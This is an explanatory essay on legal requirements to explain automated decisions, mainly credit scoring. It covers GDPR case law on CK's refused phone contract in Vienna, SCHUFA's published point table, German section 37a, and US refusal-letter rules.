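# Explainability requirements for AI: bias audits, the right to know, human oversight and risk

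## Why the law asks for explanations of AI decisions

Explainability requirements are legal duties to explain to people how an automated system works or why it produced a particular result. Some are older than modern AI. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, and its rules require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn an applicant down, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. The idea also appears in many documents with no legal force. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites a 2019 survey that found references to transparency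 or explainability in 73 of 84 prominent AI strategies.

Lawmakers hope explanations will allow auditors to look for discrimination, people to learn how a decision about them was made, human reviewers to correct the system, and someone to find dangerous faults before they do harm. All four aims apply to a decision as ordinary as refusing a loan.

### One refused loan, four readers

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. She earns €30,000 a year, owes €6,000, has held her job for eight months and lives in a postcode where many borrowers have defaulted. The bank's model estimates her chance of repaying at 71 per cent. The bank lends only to applicants above 80 per cent, so it turns her down.

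An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know whether the bank had her facts right, what counted against her, and whether it is worth applying again. If her file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name, she needs to see the file to find the error, and the model's equations would not help her.

The loan officer can overrule the model. He may know something about the applicant that the model has no field for, such as that she has been in her job for only eight months because she has just finished training as a nurse. To use that knowledge, he needs to know the reason for the model's decision. He has grounds to step in if her short employment was the main factor against her, but probably not if it was her debt.

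The discrimination auditor can learn little from this one refusal. She needs thousands of decisions, with each applicant's ethnic origin or sex if she can get it, and then a way to find which part of the model produces any difference in outcomes between the groups.

An examiner who inspects a bank's safety for the financial supervisor worries that the bank's model may be wrong about many borrowers at once. *Managing explanations*, a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) for the Bank for International Settlements, cites a warning from insurance supervisors that firms may keep underpricing risks without noticing if nobody can explain their models. The examiner needs to know what patterns the model has learned and whether they would hold in a recession.

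An applicant and an inspector need different explanations, and each would learn almost nothing from the other's. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, bases its guidance on this point. *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes between staff who use a system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors, and advises organisations to fit the detail and language to each group.

### The terms

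An explanation is an account of how a system works or why it gave a particular output, made for a particular person's use. Explainability is the degree to which anyone can give such accounts for a system. The terms are not used consistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use a separate word, interpretability, for how far a human can understand a model's inner workings, and they note that the US standards institute NIST defines the two terms almost the other way round.

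A *global explanation* describes how the bank's model behaves overall: long employment raises the score, debt lowers it, and postcode matters most for people on low incomes. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, here the 71 per cent. Developers and regulators mostly want global explanations, while customers mostly want local ones.

Some models need no separate explanation. If the bank used a scorecard that added points for each year in a job and subtracted points for each €1,000 of debt, the applicant could recalculate the score by hand. Such a scorecard is an *interpretable model*, and so is a small decision tree, which works through a series of if-then questions. A neural network with thousands of interacting parameters is not interpretable, so the bank would need a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces afterwards by probing the model or analysing its output.

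One common kind of explanation is *feature attribution*, which assigns each input an amount by which it raised or lowered the score. Suppose the average applicant scores 87 per cent. The woman's 71 is 16 points lower, and an attribution might divide the difference like this: short employment minus 9, debt minus 6, postcode minus 5, income plus 4. A method called SHAP calculates these amounts with a formula from game theory. LIME instead creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, using the formula's weights as the explanation.

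A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told that she would have got the loan with debts of €2,000 instead of €6,000. Usually several such explanations are true. She might also have got the loan with two more years in her job or a different postcode, so somebody has to choose which explanations to give her.

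*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually did. For LIME, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write a direct measure of it as the average of (g(z) − p(z))², where p is the bank's model, g is the simple formula, and z runs over the altered copies. Zero means a perfect match in that neighbourhood. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. "Short employment" is a believable reason for a refusal even when the model refused because of the postcode. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system built, not the model. Counterfactuals are less exposed to this problem, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered application through it and see whether the answer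 changes.

A *proxy* is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or sex, without being one itself. The standard example is the postcode in a segregated city. If a bank deletes ethnic origin from its data but keeps postcodes, its model can still contain most of the same information.

### Four arguments, and where each is weak

The best-known argument is that people need explanations to contest decisions. A person refused credit can contest the decision only if she knows the grounds for it, and she can know them only if the lender tells her, so the lender must tell her. The EU's highest court reads the GDPR the same way. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling about a refused phone contract, the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the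 automated decision". The preamble of the AI Act, in the 2024 text from the Council of the European Union, applies the same reasoning to policing, where systems that are not sufficiently explainable could hamper the right of defence.

A person can know the grounds for a decision and still have nothing to contest them with. Freiesleben and colleagues tried to close this gap for loan refusals and could not. Suppose an applicant learns that an almost identical applicant with €200 less debt would have got the loan, and she objects that so small a difference should not matter. Even if she is right, they prove, it follows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like hers, and the mistake may be approving the other applicant. They find three kinds of evidence that do bear on her own case: an error in her data that changes the result when corrected, relevant information that the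 model never took in, and disagreement among equally good models. If the bank had trained a hundred models that differed only in arbitrary settings, and 40 of them would have approved her, then at least 40 of the hundred are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. That casts serious doubt on the refusal unless the bank has some reason to prefer the model it used. A bank using SHAP or LIME would not normally send her any of these three kinds of evidence.

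Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard that seems more realistic, under which the information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can do that when it varies something the lender may not lawfully consider, as in "If you had been white, you would have got the loan." But a lender has no reason to volunteer that sentence. One counterfactual will rarely help a person both improve her chances next time and contest the refusal, because the first calls for a change she can make, such as paying off debt, and the second usually depends on a fact she cannot change. Checking each characteristic separately is also not enough, since a model might refuse a black woman whom it would have approved only as a white man, and the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with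 the number of characteristics. It is therefore doubtful that the grounds the lender chooses to give are the ones a person needs, and disputes over a phone contract in Vienna and over American refusal letters test that premise.

Auditors need explanations to trace discrimination to its source. Lenders may not disadvantage people for their ethnic origin, but a model can do so through proxies that nobody intended. Approval rates can show a gap between groups but not its cause. An auditor who wants to find the cause needs an account of how the model uses its inputs. The US Senate gave another reason in 1976, that creditors who "know they must explain their decisions" would be discouraged from discriminating. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* quotes an officer of one lender who thinks this works, because developers have to ask themselves whether they would be comfortable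 telling the world what they rely on. Other analysts doubt that the notices explaining these decisions are of much practical use to consumers.

Yet two of the best-known discrimination audits found bias by comparing groups, without explaining individual decisions. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes both. The news organisation ProPublica compared error rates between groups to show racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm by checking whether equal scores meant the same thing for different groups. The healthcare algorithm's developers had used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need of it. A feature attribution would have correctly listed the inputs that predict cost, but would not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Explanations may help auditors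 trace a gap between groups to particular decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that reports the usual group figures along with a ranked list of suspect rejections. For each rejection, it gives the factors responsible and the number of points that proxies took off the score. Hiring audits in New York and fraud checks in the Netherlands test whether auditors need this detail or whether group figures are enough.

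A person overseeing an AI system can correct a wrong output only if she can tell it from a right one. She can't check a bare score of 71 against what she knows of the case, but she can check the model's reasons, so she should see them. American bank regulators ask for something close to this, called "effective challenge", in their guidance on models, though they add that critics also need enough standing in the organisation to change anything. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a reviewer who sees reasons will weigh them. She may instead trust the model more simply because it gives reasons, which would add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on whether explanations reduce that bias or make it worse.

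The safety argument for explanations is that they can reveal when a model passes its tests for a bad reason. If the bank trained and tested its model only on years when house prices rose, the model may rely on rising prices and still score well. An inspector who can see what the model relies on might notice the problem before prices fall.

Huang and Grote see limited value in explanations as a way to make AI reliable. They point out that reliability is a matter of track record over many cases, and that as long as future applicants resemble the test data, it makes no difference whether anyone understands the model. When future applicants differ from the test data, explanations can serve as a sanity check, but Huang and Grote cite work suggesting that cleaner data and automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs are more efficient remedies. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI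 for Requirements Analysis*, accept that explanations can help trace faults, but only if they come from the same process that produced the decision, because an outside observer's reconstruction may have little to do with the fault. They also want explanations to cover training as well as inputs. If a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a heat map over the shell shows which part of the image influenced the decision, but the robot's operators would also want to know what in the training led to the error, since that could suggest where it will happen again. The value of explanations for this purpose therefore depends on whether they are faithful enough to expose a fault that testing missed. Researchers have examined this most directly in medical image models, which sometimes get the diagnosis right by using the wrong part of the image.

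### Explainability, transparency and auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes between transparency, explainability and auditability, which policy documents often conflate. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Auditability concerns whether it can be checked systematically and independently against a set standard, and a system can be auditable without being either transparent or explainable.

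Suppose the bank keeps its neural network secret but lets an auditor submit as many made-up applications as she likes. She sends in 10,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compares the answers. The system is auditable for differences in treatment by sex, but the public knows nothing about it, and nobody, including the auditor, can explain why the model treats the pairs as it does. If the bank published the whole network instead, the system would be transparent, but the applicant still wouldn't understand the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union took that view in the Vienna case, holding that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

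### Who audits, and what they get to see

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors work for the organisation, external auditors are independent but take its money, and third-party auditors have no such tie. Regulators are in the last group, and so are journalists and researchers, who often have no right of access and work with whatever they can collect. For those with a formal role, the usual position is roughly this:

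| Auditor | Answers to | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The organisation itself | Code, data, logs and staff; they rarely share results outside |
| Outside firms | The organisation that hires them | Whatever the contract provides |
| Public audit offices | Parliament, as a rule | Files and data of government bodies; a supplier's model may be out of reach |
| Regulators | The law that created them | Documents and data on demand, and sometimes entry to premises |
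| Court experts | The judge | What the judge orders a party to hand over, for one dispute |

Auditors can also have different kinds of access to an AI system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) define black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs, and white-box access as access to its inner workings. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Casper, Bucknall and Chan argue that queries alone are not enough. Cen and Alur treat queries as the minimum that every auditor should have, partly because an answer from the system itself is hard to dispute, but they concede that a black-box audit cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

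In practice, many outside auditors get less than that minimum. They get a data file whose contents are chosen by the organisation under audit. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage. They gave the auditor summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor only had to estimate differences between groups, which is about the simplest audit task, but common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records to protect privacy still strongly increased the error rates. A bank could hand over such a file and appear cooperative while leaving the auditor unable to detect a real disparity.

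The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to open their systems and explain them, and lets it appoint outside auditors for the purpose. National bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can obtain the documentation that companies keep under the Act. The same amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may already have the legal power to run audits of this kind, but that they may lack the resources and typically investigate in other ways.

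## A refused phone contract in Vienna and Germany's published credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells such ratings. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about how it had rated her. D&B went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough.

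According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in CK's case by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, D&B had sent her a score showing very good credit standing and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as not creditworthy, even for a payment of €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had infringed the GDPR, because CK could not tell from this how her score had come about. The decision became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to make D&B comply. The city refused on 13 January 2020, on the ground that D&B had done enough. CK challenged the refusal before the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out what exactly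 D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, who proposed this minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B gave CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance the ages that count as one age group.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's. With all this, CK could check whether the explanation was true. Suppose D&B said it rated four factors from 0 to 100 and gave them equal weight. CK's score would then be the average, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4, which can't be lower than the lowest of the four values. If all four of her values were above 70 but the phone operator had received a score of 35, D&B could not have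 used that formula. With other people's scores, she could also detect subtler misstatements, such as a formula that fit her score but nobody else's. The Vienna court thought that without some check of this kind the right to information would be worthless, since a company could send people false information. In February 2022 it put its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

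### Did the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

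Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone ask a company whether it makes such decisions about her, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" as well as their significance and "envisaged consequences" for her. The right covers far more than credit, unlike the American duty to give specific reasons for refusing a loan.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71 of the preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves, which left the right open to dispute. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it contained no such right. They pointed out that legislators had left the explanation out of the binding text and that "envisaged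 consequences" refers to the future. On their reading, a company had to describe in general how its system worked (a global explanation) but did not have to explain a decision it had already made (a local one). Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, and that they need it to exercise their other rights.

Credit agencies also argued that they only supplied a score and that their clients made the decision. The CJEU rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main private credit agency (C-634/21). According to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the court ruled that producing and passing on a score can itself be an automated decision if the score determines whether the person gets the contract. Otherwise, people like CK could be left without an explanation from either company. The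 phone operator refused her but may not have known how the score was produced, while D&B knew but could say that it had refused nobody. The CJEU had put CK's case on hold until it decided SCHUFA's, which is part of the reason she waited three years for an answer.

### What the judges decided

The judges first compared how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information has to be useful, relevant and important. They then concluded that the main purpose of the right to this information is to help people exercise their Article 22 right to contest a decision. From this they derived "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works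 and the result it produced.

That is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and it settles the basic dispute. A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result, so a general leaflet about credit scoring won't do. (The AI Act has since added a separate right to an explanation, in Article 86, for some decisions made with high-risk systems.)

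The important words for CK were "actually applied". The judges held that if D&B had shown her one profile and sent the phone operator another, she was entitled to see the one the operator received, and D&B had to explain how it had produced that result.

The CJEU also ruled that D&B could not simply send CK its formula or a description of every step, nor plead that its system was too complicated to explain. A company that uses a simple scorecard can comply easily, but compliance is harder with a large neural network because a SHAP or LIME approximation may not describe what the company "actually applied". The judgment doesn't address this problem.

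The judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient if D&B told CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. With this kind of answer, called a counterfactual explanation, D&B would not have to reveal its formula, and CK could understand the answer without any mathematics.

But D&B might get to choose which change to report. It could truthfully tell her that she would have passed at a different address, without mentioning that she would also have passed as a man, if that was true. The judgment doesn't make clear whether a company has to report on every item of data or may pick one.

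### Trade secrets

D&B originally argued that its method was secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. Secrets deserve protection, but they must be weighed against the person's rights case by case, and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

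The judges also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The expert's list of other people's scores would be handled this way. D&B can therefore no longer refuse merely by declaring its method secret, which is probably the most useful part of the ruling for people who have been refused an explanation on those grounds. But CK may have to trust the authority or court to check her explanation for her. Whichever does so must be capable of it, and the Vienna court had needed an outside expert just to know what to ask for.

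### After the ruling

The case went back to Vienna. No later decision seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether CK has learned why the operator refused her a contract. An Austrian court first found seven years ago that she had not been given a proper answer.

Other courts have been quicker. In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria applied the CJEU's judgment (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). The claimant had applied to several banks for consumer loans of €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused, mostly without giving reasons. She told the court that she felt like an outcast. The judge ordered the credit agency, named only as "S." in the published text, to tell her which of her data it had used for each score it had sent to a bank, and how each item had affected the score. The agency had to state what her score would have been without each item.

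In symbols, if f is the scoring formula and x is everything the agency knows about her, the effect of item i is f(x) − f(x without i). This instruction is much more definite than the CJEU's, and it prevents the agency from picking a convenient change to report, because the agency has to go through the whole file. The judge also saw that removing items one at a time can hide their combined effect. If a formula gives zero points for credit enquiries once a person has four or more, and a woman has six, removing any one of them leaves five and her score doesn't change. The agency could report six times that the enquiry had no effect, though together the enquiries had removed every point available for them. The judge therefore ordered the agency to group similar items that make no difference individually, and to state the score without the whole group.

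The Bayreuth judge also did not require the claimant to prove how the banks had made their decisions. Since the banks paid for the scores, the judge presumed that they relied on them, and left it to the agency to show otherwise. The judge also awarded her €3,000 in damages. This is a single first-instance judgment, and she lost on much else, including her demand that the agency stop using her age, sex and address. The agency denied having used them to score her.

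In another German case, a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Austria's data protection authority went further in September 2025 and prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for automated decisions without that person's consent, datenschutz notizen reports.

In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled partly the other way in the case of a man who wanted the general economic statistics that an agency had used to calculate his score. The court held that these statistics were not his personal data, because they were not about him in particular, so he could not get them through the ordinary right to a copy of his data. It left open whether an agency must disclose them as part of the logic involved.

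### A score that people can add up themselves

Orders like the one from Bayreuth disclose a secret formula to one person at a time, but in March 2026 SCHUFA published a new formula for everyone. The agency holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all adults in Germany, and its scores can determine whether someone gets a loan, a phone contract or a flat. Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* at the launch that people would be able to calculate their own scores. SCHUFA promises that they can do so "without any statistical expertise".

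The new score, which runs from 100 to 999, is simply the sum of the points SCHUFA awards on twelve criteria. This is the simplest kind of interpretable model, and the explanation can't be unfaithful to the model because both are the same table of points.

The change also ended an arrangement similar to the one CK had encountered. Until then, people who asked SCHUFA for their score got a "basic score", which SCHUFA calculated from its various industry scores and never passed on to companies. SCHUFA itself says the basic score "never played a role in a decision-making process". Under the new system, people see the same score as the companies that use it.

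Take a nurse of 26 who moved to Leipzig five months ago for a job. She has never missed a payment. She has had one current account for four years and has no credit card and no loans. In the past year she asked one bank about a different account, and two online shops checked her credit, some months apart. SCHUFA explains most of the criteria one by one on its website, and Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, a guide for the consumer finance site Biallo, lists all twelve. Her score comes out like this:

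| Criterion | Her situation | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Four years | 23 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | No card | 24 | 81 |
| Time at current address | Five months | 0 | 94 |
| Age of newest revolving credit | None | 36 | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | One | 82 | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | Two | 71 | 99 |
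| New instalment loans, past year | None | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | No loan | 61 | 61 |
| Credit status | Never had an instalment loan | 9 | 19 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | | **674** | **999** |

The top class starts at 776 points, according to the expatriate guide Expatica, so she is 102 short. She can now work out how different changes would affect her score. If she does nothing for a year, both kinds of enquiry stop counting, and she gains 35 and 28 points. SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months at an address and six after that, rising every year, so she would also gain at least six points for her address. Her score would then be at least 743. If she had lived at her address for twenty years and everything else were the same, she would have 768, still short of the top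 class.

A first credit card would immediately lower her score by 62 points, to 612. She would lose 24 points because SCHUFA gives 24 to people without a card and none to people who have had their first one for less than six months. She would lose another 38 because the application would count as her second banking enquiry, and SCHUFA gives 82 points for one enquiry but 44 for two. After five years, the card would earn her 59 points, 35 more than having none. On credit status, SCHUFA also gives more points to someone who has repaid an instalment loan (19) than to someone who has never needed one (nine).

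The rule for missed payments is harsher. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is open and only tells companies about the default. Once the person has paid, she gets 100 points on this criterion instead of 264, then 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years.

This does more than the CJEU asked for. With the whole table, the nurse can test every change herself, including any that SCHUFA might have preferred not to mention. She can also quickly see whether a wrong entry in her file is worth disputing.

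She can't see what a company will do with 674 points. A phone operator may want 650 or 700, and Jäger notes that some banks apply their own criteria and also look at income and spending. The company may not even be using this score. In the spring of 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's industry scores were using the new one. SCHUFA said these included eight of its hundred largest score customers, and it expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest hundred to be using it by the end of the year. Companies have until the end of 2028 to switch, a deadline SCHUFA set because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. Until a company switches, the nurse can calculate her new score exactly and still not know the one used to decide her application. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia made this objection at the launch,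 and it seems right.

### What people complained about

Some people were baffled even though the formula had been published. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), collects complaints that people brought to Germany's consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The federation picked especially striking cases, so the paper shows what kinds of complaints people made but not how common they were.

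Many complaints concerned a sudden fall in score. One person had gone up a class under the old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one. Others dropped from "outstanding" to "acceptable" although nothing in their finances had changed, and those who asked why sometimes got only a general description of the procedure. SCHUFA says that the old and new scores cannot be compared, since it has added criteria and changed the influence of others. That is a fair point, but explaining a fall requires both formulas, and SCHUFA has published only the new one. A person can use the published table to see why she has 674 points now, but not why she used to be in a better class.

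Another complaint came from a man who wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA would do so only if he provided a certificate of registration, which he would have to pay for, and it did not tell him where its own information came from. The published criteria may well have helped him see which entry to challenge, but he had no cheap way to get it corrected. Another man wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had received no reply by early May.

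More explanation would not have helped with the remaining complaints. One person asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" This person understood the criterion and objected to it. So did a man who loses points because he regularly compares prices and switches providers. A third had more than €300,000 at hand and no debts, and got 695 points. He could work out from the table that none of the twelve criteria measures income or savings and that having no mortgage lowers the score by 55 points, but he would presumably be just as annoyed.

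A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the ordinary circumstances of his age as risks. The published points partly support his complaint. If he got his first overdraft and credit card at 18, he can have at most 23 of the 69 points for his oldest bank contract and fewer than 59 of the 81 for his card. More than 68 points are therefore unavailable to him, however carefully he behaves. SCHUFA says it does not use age, but it scores the age of a person's oldest contracts, which is a proxy for the person's own age.

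SCHUFA defends these criteria on statistical grounds. It says that people who have moved recently get into payment difficulties more often, and that people with mortgages default less, partly because a bank has already examined their finances in detail. It told Jäger that two thirds of 18-to-25-year-olds are in its "good" or "outstanding" classes and that scores can improve quickly. SCHUFA also says it has reduced the weight of credit enquiries to about 20 per cent, from 40 per cent in the previous score for banks. This is consistent with the table, where enquiries account for 216 of the 999 points.

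SCHUFA may be right about all of this, but its defence is that the criterion predicts well, which doesn't answer the person who asked about the flat. The complaint is that it's unfair to mark someone down for moving house because other people who moved didn't pay their bills. A criterion can predict well and still be unfair, and even if the explanation is clear, a person can only learn from it which criterion was used.

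It also leaves the nurse in an odd position if she wants to contest her score, because her data and the addition are both correct. She could tell a human reviewer something the score leaves out, such as her move for a permanent hospital job, and a sensible reviewer might give that some weight. But if she thinks her address should not count at all, she is objecting to the rule itself, and she needs a legislator, regulator or court willing to review it.

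Publication does help with that indirectly. While the formula was secret, consumer groups could only complain about the secrecy, but now they can argue about the 94 points for staying put. The disadvantage is that a published score can also pressure people to live in ways that raise it. Some told vzbv that they felt pushed to keep contracts they would rather cancel, and SCHUFA itself recommends choosing financial products one can keep long term. That may help the score, but it could be poor advice for someone whose bank has just raised its fees.

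### What German law has required since November 2026

The German parliament has since dealt with both the explanation of scores and their criteria. An earlier attempt to regulate scoring had lapsed with the previous parliament. The legal affairs committee set out the new rule, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), with a starting date of 20 November 2026.

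After the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, a decisive score was an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies, so credit agencies needed one. In the committee's wording, Section 37a uses the exception for decisions that national law authorises. It permits scores that predict a person's behaviour for the purpose of a contract, and credit agencies' scores of ability and willingness to pay, as long as they meet its conditions.

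Some conditions forbid calculating a score from a person's age, sex or name, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, address data, or the categories that the GDPR specially protects, such as health and ethnic origin. Children may not be scored at all. Any other data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method. An unpaid debt may count only in certain cases, for instance if a court has confirmed it, or if the debtor has not disputed it and has received at least two written reminders and a warning that a credit agency might take it into account.

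Others concern the explanation. On request, whoever produces the score must tell the person, in clear and simple language:

- which of her data and which criteria went into it;
- how the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria with the most influence, weigh against one another;
- how much the particular score can actually tell anyone;
- which scores the agency has produced and who received them.

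Most of this is already public for the new SCHUFA score. The duty matters more for other agencies and for the older scores that many companies still buy. It requires less than the Bayreuth court did, since an agency need only give the weights of the most influential criteria and does not have to recalculate the score without each item. The third item on the list is unusual because a person may learn from it that her score is a rough guess, which few refusal letters include.

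Agencies have to keep the necessary information for only one year, which is short given that the most recent score in the Bayreuth case was eighteen months old when the court gave its judgment. People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their side and have a human decide, though vzbv notes that they will still have to enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

The GDPR may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, a change that the EU's data protection authorities have criticised. The proposal is separate from the one that amended the AI Act, and it was still in dispute when the Austrian court ruled on economic statistics in June 2026.

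In Germany the next argument may well be about the ban on address data. The ban clearly covers a street name or postcode. It is less clear whether it also covers how long someone has lived at an address, and the section does not define "address data". If a court reads the ban that broadly, SCHUFA will have to drop the criterion, and the nurse in Leipzig will have her 674 points out of a possible 905.

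## Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

CK had to go to court in Vienna to get an explanation. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons, or tell her how to get them, within 30 days of receiving her complete application.

Before the 1970s, American credit managers relied openly on "judgment" and "intuition". Women typically needed a man to co-sign, even if they worked full time, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A federal appeals court later called that requirement perhaps the most significant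 of the 1976 changes.

Congress wanted lenders to give reasons for refusals in order to educate borrowers as well as to discourage discrimination. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the Senate's report on the educational purpose. Someone who knows why a lender refused her can try to improve her credit, or correct the mistake if the lender acted on "misinformation or inadequate information".

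### What the letter has to contain

Regulation B sets out the details. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took it over in 2011. A refusal letter, which American lawyers call an adverse action notice, must state the specific "principal" reasons. The lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Lenders must give the same notice when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit.

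The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of an official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. If a computer scored the application and the applicant failed at that stage, the reasons must come from the score, not from something a loan officer noticed afterwards.

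The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders give a reason as briefly as "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant's was too short. The applicant can probably guess that, but if the reason is less familiar, such as the number of accounts she holds, she may not know whether the lender wanted more or fewer.

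Lenders must also decide which reasons are the principal ones. On a scorecard, every factor earns points, and the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for a reference group. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average. If she gets 30 points for card use where the average is 70, and 45 for income where the average is 60, card use comes first.

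Under the commentary, a lender may use as its reference group either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method with "substantially similar" results.

### Drawing reasons from a complex model

With a neural network, the effect of heavy card use on an applicant's score can depend on the rest of the application. Heavy use may lower the score slightly for someone with a high income and sharply for someone with a low income. Because the network doesn't score the two factors separately, the lender needs a rule for dividing the shortfall between card use and income.

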